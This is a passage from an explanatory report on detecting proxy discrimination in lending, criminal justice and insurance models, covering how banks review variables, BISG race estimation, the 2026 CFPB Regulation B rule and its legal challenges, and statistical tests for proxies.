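These results do not show whether the four models would have flagged the proxies if asked, since a model can identify a proxy and still rely on it. Wu and Xiao also did not test people, so human reviewers might misread numbered levels in the same way. Across their conditions, a model's ranking errors were only weakly related to its reliance on proxies, so choosing the most accurate setup would not reliably remove the excess reliance.

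As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that takes a large set of variables written by language models and counts how many are proxies. The closest in method is an older study by Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024), *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*. They had four models write variables for 27 datasets and counted which mathematical operations the models used. GPT-4o-mini, for example, multiplied two columns in about a third of cases. Küken and colleagues studied predictive performance and did not check the variables against protected attributes. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* presents a framework for detecting proxies among a model's variables. It suggests applying the same logic to the text that a language model reads, for example by removing references to a group, but leaves the testing to future research.

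### A pattern in mugshots that people had to name

Language models at least start from columns that have names. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) instead uses photographs to study what influences judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, when they decide whether to jail defendants before trial.

Using only the pixels of defendants' mugshots, an algorithm accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions about whether to jail them. Defendants in the top quarter of its predictions were 20.4 percentage points more likely to go to jail than those in the bottom quarter. By comparison, the gap between defendants arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points.

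Race was an obvious possible explanation, so Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for it, along with skin tone, sex, age and impressions that psychologists already knew to matter, such as how trustworthy or dominant a face looks. Together these explained part of the pattern, but the algorithm's prediction remained strongly related to the judges' decisions.

The researchers could not tell from the algorithm what else it was using, so they made the pattern visible. They used a second neural network to generate realistic artificial faces, then altered each face step by step until the predicted chance of jail changed. This produced pairs of similar faces with different predictions. They steered the alterations away from characteristics they already knew about, because otherwise the pairs might have differed only in sex or skin tone.

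People looked at a series of these pairs, guessed which face the algorithm rated as likelier to go to jail, and learned whether they were right. Afterward they described the difference in their own words, which yielded the variable "well-groomed". Other people then rated real mugshots for grooming, and defendants with higher ratings were less likely to go to jail. Repeating the procedure with grooming held constant produced a second variable, "heavy-faced", meaning a wider or fuller face. Defendants rated as more heavy-faced were also less likely to go to jail. Both relationships held after controls for demographics and for the known psychological impressions, and neither lay people nor experts had already identified either variable.

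In this study, people named a pattern, and the researchers dealt with race themselves through image design and statistics. Li and colleagues' engineers had a different job, but neither group did proxy review.

Grooming still predicted jail after race was added to the model, which is fairly good evidence that its predictive power didn't come entirely from race. But a variable can pass this test and still differ sharply between racial groups, so a system that used it to make decisions could produce a low adverse impact ratio. Part of the variable's predictive power could also come from race, which is enough to meet Prince and Schwarcz's second condition.

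The controls also account only for what somebody has measured. An unkempt appearance may reflect homelessness or mental illness, and a very thin face may reflect disease or drug use, but mugshots and arrest records capture none of these well. The grooming ratings could also be biased if raters judged equally neat Black and white people differently, for instance because of hairstyle. "Well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" describe only part of what the algorithm found in the photographs, so a reviewer who approved both would not have approved everything the algorithm was using.

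## How US banks review the variables in their credit models

American lenders have tested their credit models for discrimination for decades, but outsiders know little about how they do it, partly because bank examinations are confidential. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) give the first account based on research with the people involved. They interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organizations, but nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator. Some participants may have left out practices that would embarrass their employers. The study describes how lenders review their models but does not measure how many proxies the reviews catch or how often they flag variables that are not proxies.

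All the participants who worked at lenders covered by federal credit discrimination law described a team responsible for complying with it. One reason is that financial regulators can send examiners to a bank without a complaint, whereas the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission mostly waits for workers to complain. A lawyer at one institution said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review."

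### Reading the variable list

Banks usually begin the review by rating the risk of the model as a whole. Models used to decide who gets a loan, or at what price, get the closest scrutiny because they affect consumers directly.

Reviewers then read the list of variables, looking for protected attributes and obvious proxies for them. They also ask whether each variable has an intuitive link to creditworthiness, which can lead them to remove a proxy that nobody has recognized as one. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that the time between grocery trips correlates with race might still reject that variable because it has no clear connection to repaying a loan.

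But a variable can have an intuitive link to repayment and still be a proxy. An applicant's college, which the online lenders Upstart and Earnest have used, plausibly affects future income and may also reveal race. AI systems could also make it less useful to ask whether a variable has an intuitive link. Li and colleagues' system writes a reason for every variable it proposes, so a reviewer would start with a plausible explanation.

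Many institutions keep color-coded lists of variables, according to a former regulator. Models may not use red variables, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. These lists save reviewers from judging the same variable repeatedly. A formula that an AI system has just written won't be on any list, even if every variable in it is green.

Lenders also check numerically whether a variable is "highly correlated" with a protected attribute. Checking variables one at a time can miss several that together act as a proxy. To measure correlation with race, a lender needs to know or estimate each applicant's race.

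### Estimating race from a name and an address

Mortgage applicants may disclose their race, but for other loans lenders generally don't have this information. In a letter to the government arguing against disparate impact claims in credit, the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, wrote that the law generally prohibits creditors from collecting it (AFSA 2018). Black and colleagues write that lenders may collect it, but that the law requires those who do to test for discrimination.

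Most estimate race instead, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on credit discrimination, described BISG in a white paper, and many lenders took this as tacit approval. The method starts with the racial makeup of everyone who has the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives. It calculates a weight for each racial group:

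Weight = share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group who live in the neighborhood

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. Neighborhood A is home to 8 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 of every 100,000 white Americans. For someone who lives there and has this surname:

Black: 0.6 × 8 = 4.8

White: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

Chance of being Black: 4.8 / (4.8 + 0.8) = 86%

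Neighborhood B is home to 1 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 4 of every 100,000 white Americans. Someone with the same surname who lives there has a 27% chance of being Black.

BISG makes some predictable mistakes. It can be wrong about people who took a spouse's surname. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the estimate often depends mainly on the address. As a result, the method tends to miss Black people in mostly white neighborhoods and white people in mostly Black ones. It also assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

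Even if the percentages are right, using them can distort the adverse impact ratio. Suppose 100 people with this surname in each neighborhood apply for loans, and 86 of those from A and 27 of those from B are Black. The lender could assign each applicant to the likelier group, which would count everyone from A as Black and everyone from B as white. Or it could count each applicant from A as 0.86 of a Black applicant and 0.14 of a white one, and each applicant from B as 0.27 and 0.73.

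The table shows the results of both methods for two imaginary lenders. One approves 50% of applicants from A and 80% of those from B, regardless of race. The other approves 50% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, wherever they live.

| What approval depends on | True ratio | Estimate using the likelier group | Estimate using fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
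| Race | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The lender that decides by race gets an estimate of 0.85 if it uses fractions, above the usual warning level of 0.8. BISG assigns the same racial probabilities to a Black applicant and a white neighbor with the same surname, so it counts some rejections of Black applicants as rejections of white applicants.

Estimated race can also mislead a reviewer who checks a single variable. A purchase made by every Black applicant in this example and no white applicant would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the estimated chance of being Black, while a variable that recorded the applicant's neighborhood would have a correlation of 1. If the lender knew everyone's actual race, the correlation would be 1 for the purchase and about 0.6 for the neighborhood. The distortion would be smaller in a real pool of applicants with many surnames, especially for groups whose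 surnames are more distinctive. Still, lenders that rely on BISG can more easily detect a variable that tracks where applicants live than one that tracks race among people in the same neighborhood.

One participant, who had worked as both a regulator and a vendor, said BISG was imperfect but something "we can all coalesce around." According to Black and colleagues, its acceptance has given lenders a reason not to collect self-reported data. Lenders have no comparable method for most other protected attributes, such as disability. An engineer said firms mostly tested for race and sex and weren't very interested in going further because regulators seemed satisfied.

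### Testing the whole model

Models with the highest risk ratings also get a disparate impact test. Reviewers calculate the adverse impact ratio or compare the groups' average scores, then judge whether any gap is too large to be due to chance and large enough to matter. Each lender chooses its own measures and thresholds because regulators never prescribed any.

One institution compares the default rates that a model predicts for each group with the group's past default rates. If the model doesn't make the gap worse, the institution considers it low risk. A model that relies on a proxy can pass this test. In the earlier lending example, the groups' actual default rates were 30% and 10%, and a model based on the shopping habit would predict:

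Group that defaults more: 0.8 × 26% + 0.2 × 14% = 23.6%

Other group: 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 14% = 16.4%

The predicted gap is about 7 percentage points and the historical gap is 20, so the model passes easily.

Another lender often skips statistical testing if a model uses only credit records and the usual application questions. Its lawyer explained that the staff weren't sure what they would change if they found a disparity.

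### Removing one variable at a time

A lender that finds a disparity may look for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning a model that predicts about as well with smaller gaps between groups. Most participants said their main method was drop-one analysis, in which the lender retrains the model repeatedly, leaving out a different variable each time, and records how its accuracy and the gap change. This can link a disparity to a particular variable.

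Many of the people who described drop-one analysis doubted that it works on complex models. One, who had been both an engineer and a regulator, called it an "old school method" that no longer works, and another engineer said the industry was moving away from it. Overlap between variables is one likely reason. In this invented example, two shopping variables carry nearly the same information about race:

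| Variable removed | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Days between grocery trips | 0.72 |
| Type of grocery store | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.84 |

Drop-one analysis would flag neither variable, because when one is removed the model can use the other. The lender could try removing pairs, but with 200 variables it would have to train 19,900 models. It would still have to interpret the results, since removing a variable such as income might narrow the gap even if income predicts repayment for reasons unrelated to race.

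Even if the analysis identifies a proxy, the lender may keep it. A former regulator said several companies accepted no loss of performance. A vendor described modelers whose model scored 0.5 on a measure of how well it separates people who default from people who don't. They rejected alternatives that scored 0.49. The vendor pointed out that lenders let models get 2.5% or 5% worse with age before retraining them.

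If a bank rejected any change that made its model less accurate, it would keep a proxy like the shopping habit unless other variables could make up for the lost accuracy. The fair lending team only gives advice, so executives can decide that a fairer model isn't worth the cost and accept the legal risk.

A few lenders search much more widely, training thousands of candidate models with different designs and choosing the one with the smallest disparities among those that perform within 1 or 2% of the best. One engineer's firm used generative adversarial networks, which train neural networks against each other, and found them far more effective than drop-one analysis. Such methods can shrink a disparity without revealing which variables were proxies.

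### The wall between builders and testers

At many banks, the people who build a model can't see data on applicants' race or sex. A separate team has that data and runs the tests. Banks do this mainly to avoid disparate treatment, since builders can't put data they don't have into a model. Many lenders go further and read the law to mean that information about protected attributes should play no part in developing a model, even to make it fairer. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading.

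Often the builders can't see the test results either. An engineer said that after a bad result, builders "would just be told to change the model" without learning how. They change something, send the model back, and wait to hear whether it passes. Even if the testers know which variable caused the disparity, the builder who could replace it may never find out, and may propose a similar variable next time. An AI system that proposes variables for the builders might do the same, because its record of past attempts would not show whether a variable had widened a racial gap.

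One institution gives its model builders an automatic tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race. It limits how often they can use the tool, because a builder who tested 150 versions of a model could work out from the changing results which variables carried information about race. The institution's lawyers regard that as indirect access to the data on race.

Some participants had become frustrated enough with the separation between model building and disparity testing to leave their jobs. A few firms now let the team that builds a model also test it for disparities, but only after the team has developed the best-performing model.

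### The federal rule of April 2026

Lenders had to do much of this work under Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule that removed the test, effective July 21. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, sets out the old and new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

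The rule still covers some proxies. According to the CFPB's official commentary, a neutral criterion can violate the Act if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected attribute. This standard closely resembles what Hellman calls the intentional account. A lender that chooses a variable to screen out Black applicants still breaks the rule. If an AI system finds the same variable and nobody at the lender knows why it works, Regulation B no longer covers it.

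The law is less clear when a lender discovers that a variable is a proxy and keeps it because it is profitable. In the *Feeney* case on veterans' preferences, the Supreme Court distinguished between knowing about an effect and acting to cause it. If courts read the new commentary the same way, this lender might also avoid liability.

Participants in Black and colleagues' study described reading variable lists and checking correlations as ways to prevent disparate treatment, so lenders still have a federal reason to do both. Outside home lending, they have much less reason to test for disparate impact or search for fairer models. One lawyer said that testing without a legal mandate could add legal risk, presumably because the results could be used against the lender. The interviews took place before the final rule, so they can't show whether lenders have cut back since.

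The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Act allows disparate impact claims. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its regulation on such claims, but an agency can't overturn the Court's decision. Lenders must also still tell applicants why they were rejected, as Amoco had to tell Cherry.

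State laws matter more for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may break state law. New Jersey adopted a broad disparate impact rule in late 2025, and by September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association had sued to block it (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). Federal agencies are reducing enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission, which brought the case against Amoco, had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims by August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

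### Arguments over the rule

The main legal dispute is whether the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as people's motives, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes, and doesn't mention effects. The CFPB argues that following the text matters more than preserving an interpretation people have relied on.

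The National Consumer Law Center replies that the Supreme Court had already found disparate impact in similar language in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employment case. A Senate report from 1976 shows that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded the credit law, and Congress has since amended the law several times without rejecting the effects test. The comparison is imperfect because the employment statute in *Griggs* also mentions practices that "adversely affect" workers. The Senate report is better evidence of what Congress wanted, but judges who prioritize the statute's text may give it little weight. Lower courts have generally accepted disparate impact claims under the credit law, as Judge Evans did in *Cherry*, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether the law allows them.

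The CFPB also argues that disparate impact liability encourages lenders to even out results by disadvantaging some people because of their protected attributes. Mortgage bankers similarly claim that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The National Association of Consumer Advocates objects in its *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that the CFPB could not produce a single concrete example of the harm.

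The interviews give the CFPB's argument little support. Lenders were so worried about disparate treatment that they hid race from their model builders and avoided methods that might have made models fairer. But some used racial gaps to choose between finished models, which a critic could call race-conscious.

AFSA's complaint that estimates of race are flawed has more merit. The BISG example shows that errors in these estimates can make a lender's ratio look worse than it is. They can also make it look better, so they are as much a reason to collect accurate data as to abandon the test.

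Supporters of the rule also say it makes compliance clearer. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a law blog post, praises the rule's "evidentiary rigor" and attention to practical compliance. Several participants in Black and colleagues' study had wanted clearer guidance, but they were asking for a number for how much accuracy to give up for a fairer model.

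### The lawsuits

Two lawsuits ask federal courts to strike down the changes. Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, along with two fair lending consultancies. They did not ask Judge Howell to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it took effect in July as planned. The two sides will file written arguments until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, which expects the case to reach the Supreme Court.

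The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the other suit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center is one of the organizations representing them. As of December 5, 2026, neither court appears to have ruled on whether the rule is valid.

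A ruling might not settle whether the Act covers disparate impact. The plaintiffs in Washington also argue that the CFPB allowed too little time for public comment, failed to analyze the costs properly, and had an acting director with no authority to issue the rule. If the judge agreed with any of these arguments, she could strike down the rule without deciding what the Act means. The effects test would then return to Regulation B, but the CFPB could try to remove it again.

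## A statistical test of a single variable, and what it misses

Lenders often check whether a variable correlates with race, but they can't decide from the correlation alone whether to remove the variable. Income, for example, correlates with race but also affects whether people can repay. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, studied algorithms that help decide which defendants to release before trial. They concluded that banning every input that correlates with race would be unworkable, because nearly all of them do. A more useful test would separate the part of a variable that measures something legitimate from the part that doesn't.

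### The input accountability test

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2021) take such a test from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which women challenged a prison's minimum height and weight for guards. The prison argued that guards needed strength, and that taller and heavier people tend to be stronger. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, saying that if the job required strength, the prison could test for it directly.

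The input accountability test splits a variable into a part that tracks a legitimate target, here strength, and a remainder:

Height = α × strength + remainder

The prison would fit this equation to records of its existing guards. The number α shows how much height tends to rise with each extra unit of strength. Each guard's remainder is the gap between their actual height and the height that the equation predicts from their strength. A second equation checks whether the remainder differs between men and women:

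Remainder = b₀ + b₁ × female

If b₁ is zero, height passes the test. If women are shorter than men of the same strength, b₁ is negative and height fails. Bartlett and colleagues would then exclude it, even if it helps predict who can do the job.

A variable can pass this test and still favor men, because the test permits any disparity that comes from the target itself. For example, a perfectly accurate strength exam has no remainder, so it passes, even though more men than women would meet the standard.

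In an earlier version of *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues simulated a prison with 800 guards and 1,200 applicants. A minimum height of 5'10" rejected 93% of the women who applied and 61% of the men. Strength might explain that gap, because the simulated women were also weaker on average. But among the guards, women were still about 35 percentage points less likely than men to reach the cutoff after the researchers accounted for strength, so height failed the test. A measure of muscle mass passed, because the remaining difference between women and men was only about 1 percentage point and could easily be due to chance.

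Credit has no single target equivalent to strength, so a lender needs several, such as income, wealth and existing debt. In a set of slides titled *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020) applied the test to about 307,000 consumer loans from a lender in Eastern Europe. They checked whether 37 other variables, on matters such as occupation, housing and family life, were biased against women. Three failed: having a non-civil marriage, giving an employer's phone number, and the loan-to-value ratio on earlier purchases.

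People in non-civil marriages defaulted less, so the model rated them as lower risk. But women were about 7 percentage points less likely than men with similar finances to be in one, so they were less likely to benefit. Widowhood also predicted fewer defaults, and women were about 4 points more likely to be widowed. The researchers kept that variable because it helped women. A male applicant might object, since credit law protects both sexes.

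Dropping the three variables slightly reduced the model's AUC, a measure of accuracy, from 0.7434 to 0.7409. The targets alone gave an AUC of 0.7217, so the lender would lose about 12% of the gain from the extra variables.

Only 3 of 37 variables failed the test, but that result depends on the choice of targets, which included credit scores and car ownership. If women have lower credit scores than equally reliable men, a variable that reproduces that gap can pass.

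### Comparing people within the same group

A lender with default records can also check whether a variable predicts default among members of the same group. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and the variable applies to 200 people in A and 500 in B. People in A default at 5% and people in B at 15%, whether or not the variable applies to them.

| | Defaults among people with the variable | Defaults among people without it |
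|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Group B | 75 of 500 (15%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |
| Both groups | 85 of 700 (12.1%) | 115 of 1,300 (8.8%) |

The bottom row makes the variable look predictive but, like the shopping habit described earlier, it predicts nothing within either group.

Real variables are rarely so clear-cut. Suppose that in both groups, people with the variable default more often than people without it, by the same number of percentage points, while the groups' overall default rates stay at 5% and 15%.

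| Difference within each group | Difference when the groups are pooled | Share of the pooled difference due to group membership |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.3 points | 100% |
| 1 point | 4.2 points | 76% |
| 10 points | 12.3 points | 19% |

In the last row, the default rates are 13% and 3% in group A, and 20% and 10% in group B. The variable now predicts risk well, but about a fifth of its apparent predictive value still comes from group membership. Only the first row meets the Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy, though all three could satisfy Prince and Schwarcz's "at least in part". A reviewer who is satisfied with neither definition has to decide how large a share from group membership is too much.

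Yang and Dobbie would correct the model instead of dropping the variable. One of their methods includes race when training the model, so that the weights on other variables don't pick up the effect of race. The model then makes predictions as if everyone were the same race. In the last row, the variable would count for 10 points instead of 12.3. In data from New York City, their two methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants the algorithm would detain.

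Bartlett and colleagues object that a model trained this way uses the protected attribute, which they regard as disparate treatment, and that its errors can still fall more heavily on one group. Yang and Dobbie reply that the method doesn't treat anyone differently because of their race. Their reply is persuasive for the final score, which doesn't depend on the applicant's own race, but it may not satisfy lenders who keep all information about race out of model development.

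### Why the two tests can disagree

The within-group comparison tests whether the variable predicts default among people in the same group. The input accountability test compares people with the same value of the target to see whether the variable differs between groups.

Suppose a lender used repayment itself as the target. In the last row of the table, 47% of the people in group B who repaid have the variable, compared with 18% of those in group A. The variable would fail the input accountability test, although most of its predictive value is unrelated to group membership.

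Even a perfect measure of risk could fail the test. Suppose every applicant has either a 20% or a 5% chance of default, and a variable identifies exactly which. Of 1,000 applicants in each group, 200 in group A and 500 in group B are high-risk.

High-risk share of people who repay in A: 160 / 920 = 17%

High-risk share of people who repay in B: 400 / 875 = 46%

The variable fails the test because it differs between groups among people who repaid. Yet once a lender knows an applicant's risk, group membership gives no further information about the variable. Most high-risk people repay, so repayment is a poor measure of how risky someone was. Using income, debts and other causes of default as targets reduces this problem, but the lender then has to defend its list of causes.

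### Two coins that reveal the group

Both tests examine one variable at a time, so they can miss a proxy formed by a combination of variables. Suppose a lender's data contain two variables that behave like coin flips, and people belong to group B whenever the two values differ.

| First coin | Second coin | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | A |
| Heads | Tails | B |
| Tails | Heads | B |
| Tails | Tails | A |

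Half of the people whose first coin landed heads are in group A and half are in group B. The same is true for tails and for the second coin, so neither coin is correlated with the group and each would pass every test so far. If the groups default at 5% and 15%, each coin alone also looks useless for predicting default, because people with heads and people with tails both default at 10%. But a model that compares the two coins can sort everyone into the right group and predict a default rate of 5% or 15%.

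Drop-one analysis missed the two overlapping grocery variables, but it would reveal this proxy, because removing either coin makes the other useless and the gap in predictions disappears.

Bartlett and colleagues suggest extending their test to transformations of the variables, but they leave combinations largely to future work. The Eastern European lender recorded 124 variables, which form 7,626 pairs. Checking every pair could still miss a proxy that depends on three variables. For example, if people belonged to group B whenever three coins showed an odd number of heads, no two of the coins would help predict membership, but all three together would determine it. The 124 variables form 310,124 sets of three.

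An AI system that writes formulas could make such a proxy easier to find, because a simple correlation check would catch it if the system proposed "the coins differ" as a new variable. Reviewers have no such variable to check when the prediction model compares the coins internally.

An alternative is to test all the variables together. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* trains a model to predict the protected attribute from everything else in the data, and uses the model's AUC to measure how strong the proxies are. For the two coins, a flexible model would score 1, but a model that can only add up each variable's separate effect would score 0.5. A high score also doesn't identify which variables to remove.

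### How much ordinary data reveal

The coins are an artificial case. A more realistic worry is that many weak clues add up. Suppose 55% of group B and 45% of group A have a certain characteristic, and the data contain many characteristics like it. If the groups are equally large and the characteristics are unrelated to each other within each group, counting them identifies a person's group this often:

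| Number of characteristics | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 100 | About 84% |
| 400 | About 98% |

Real variables overlap, so each new one usually adds less than this calculation assumes.

The law professor Gillis tried to predict race from detailed mortgage applications in Boston. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) reports that the traditional inputs to loan pricing predicted race better than ZIP codes did. A reviewer who removed the ZIP code and approved the traditional inputs would therefore have left the stronger predictors of race in place.

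A model that could reconstruct race doesn't necessarily do so when it predicts default. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. The researchers attributed the changes mainly to the new models' ability to fit more complicated relationships between permitted variables and default, and less to their ability to reconstruct race.

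Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that more data do not always reveal much more. They predicted the race of about 5 million American patients, first from names and addresses and then with over 1,000 additional variables, including diagnoses, allergies and insurance plans. The extra variables improved the predictions only a little, and many errors remained.

This is some of the best evidence against the idea that any large dataset reveals race almost perfectly. But the comparison started with names and addresses, which already reveal a lot about race, so it doesn't show how much the health variables would reveal on their own. A lender that leaves names and addresses out of its model would need to know that. Medical records may also reveal more or less about race than records of spending or phone use do.

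### Searching for proxies inside a linear model

If a model simply adds up its inputs, an algorithm can search it for combined proxies. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, a 2018 conference paper, do this for models of the form:

Output = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

Each X is a variable and each β is its weight. A component is any part of this sum, and it can include a fraction of a term, such as 70% of β₁X₁ plus all of β₂X₂. The algorithm looks for a component that scores highly on two measures:

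Association = (correlation between the component and the protected attribute)²

Influence = variance of the component / variance of the output

A component counts as a proxy for race if its association with race and its influence on the output both reach thresholds that the reviewer has chosen. A component that tracks race but barely affects the output doesn't count, and neither does an influential component that is unrelated to race.

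For example, suppose that purchases of a product depend on group membership, which contributes a variance of 1, and household size, which contributes 4. Large households buy more of everything, which hides most of the difference between groups. A model starts with purchases, subtracts household size, and adds an unrelated third term with a variance of 3. Household size cancels out, so the output's variance is 1 + 3 = 4.

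| Component | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 1/5 = 0.2 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| Household size | 0 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Purchases minus household size | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

With thresholds of 0.5 for association and 0.2 for influence, neither variable alone is a proxy, but the two together are. Influence can exceed 1 because a model's terms can partly cancel each other.

An exact search can take too long, so Yeom and colleagues also offer a faster approximate one. The faster search can raise false alarms, but if it finds nothing, the model contains no proxy at the chosen thresholds.

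A person then has to decide whether any proxy is justified. Reviewers can exempt one variable as a business necessity, and the algorithm will look for proxies that don't depend on it. Yeom and colleagues tried this on two law enforcement datasets. In one, the strongest proxy became much weaker after the exemption, which suggests that the exempted variable was largely responsible for its strength. Reviewers can then focus on whether police have a good reason to use that variable.

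The search would not find the two coins, because no weighted sum of them correlates with the group. This doesn't matter for a linear model, which can't compare the coins either. Many modern credit models can compare them, but the method doesn't cover those models.

### Rare values and insurance prices

A variable may reveal group membership through only a few of its values. A very long credit history, for instance, usually belongs to an older person, while a short one may belong to someone of any age. *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, whose author works for the online lender Upstart, proposes a test for such cases. The reviewer divides the variable's values into ranges and finds the range where the protected group makes up the largest share of people. The variable is a proxy if that share reaches a threshold T:

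T = (B × p) / (1 − p + B × p)

Here p is the group's share of the population. The reviewer chooses B, how many times more common the range must be among group members than among everyone else. If B is 19 and the group makes up 20% of the population, T is 3.8 / 4.6, or 83%.

The formula requires equally strong evidence for large and small groups. By contrast, a fixed threshold of 95% would require a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and 614 for one that makes up 3%, so hardly any variable would count as a proxy for the smaller group.

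In a simulation, one variable had a correlation of only 0.02 with membership in a group that made up 20% of the population. But the group made up 86% of the people in one narrow range of the variable's values, enough for the variable to fail the test. A reviewer who looked only at correlations would have missed this concentration.

The test has the opposite weakness in the first lending example, where the variable predicted default only through group membership. Half of group B and a fifth of group A had that variable, a ratio of 2.5, so it would pass if the test's limit, B, were 19 or even 3. The test measures how well a variable reveals the group, but not whether that is why the variable predicts default. It also examines variables separately, so the two coins would pass.

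Insurance auditors use a test that is closer to the within-group comparison. They run one regression of premiums without the protected attribute and another with it. If a variable's coefficient changes, some of its effect in the first regression came from its link to the group. In the last row of the earlier table, for example, the coefficient would fall from 12.3 to 10.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, found an error in how auditors usually test whether such a change is larger than chance would produce. The standard formula treats the two regressions as independent, but both explain the same prices, so their errors largely cancel when the auditor subtracts one coefficient from the other. Suppose each coefficient has a standard error of 10, the two errors have a correlation of 0.98, and the coefficient changes by 6.

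Standard formula: √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so the change is 0.4 standard errors

Corrected formula: √(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.98 × 10 × 10) = 2, so the change is 3 standard errors

This change would count as noise under the standard formula but as strong evidence under the corrected one. Huang and Hooker applied both formulas to quoted premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The standard formula flagged none of the insurers. With the corrected formula, all 34 showed a statistically significant change, and 16 of the changes also exceeded the researchers' size threshold for flagging an insurer.

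The data described ZIP codes instead of individual drivers, and the researchers had to estimate the protected attribute, so they present the results as an illustration, not a verdict on any insurer. Still, the comparison shows that auditors can run the right test on the right data and miss every case because of the formula they use for the standard error. Colorado and New York already require firms to show that their pricing systems don't discriminate.

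### Data, a target and a threshold

All these tests need data on the protected attribute. When firms have to estimate race, errors in the estimates carry over into the test results. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines this problem in lending and insurance. If a firm neither records nor estimates an attribute, such as disability, its reviewers can rely only on their own judgment.

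Reviewers also need a defensible target, at least when deciding whether a firm may keep a variable that reveals the group. In lending, courts accept creditworthiness as a target, but not profit. A lender could make more money by charging more to borrowers who are unlikely to shop around, and Bartlett and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of pricing leads to higher rates for minority borrowers. A variable that perfectly measures willingness to shop around might therefore still be unacceptable.

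A legitimate target can go wrong if the data measure it badly. Arrest records are a biased measure of crime if police patrol minority neighborhoods more heavily. Lenders see defaults only among people they approved. And if managers underrate strong women, the measured target contains an error that depends on sex:

Height = α × (strength + error) + remainder

The first equation then attributes part of the difference between men and women to the target, so the remainder can look unbiased. Bartlett and colleagues simulated managers who underrated women in this way, and caught the bias by treating the performance score as the variable and muscle mass as the target. Women scored about 9 points lower than men with the same muscle mass. The check worked because the prison had a second, unbiased measure of strength.

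*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* suggests that such errors deserve particular attention. The researchers changed some favorable outcomes to unfavorable ones for disadvantaged groups in the training data, then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Biased outcomes combined with proxies could do far more harm than having too few members of those groups in the data.

Finally, someone has to set a threshold for the test. Statistical significance is a poor threshold for large datasets, because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough people. When Bartlett and colleagues simulated 2 million guards, the unbiased muscle-mass measure failed their test because of a difference of 0.13 percentage points. They suggest also calculating the chance that a randomly chosen woman does worse than a randomly chosen man. In the loan data, they accepted any result within 1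 percentage point of 50%.

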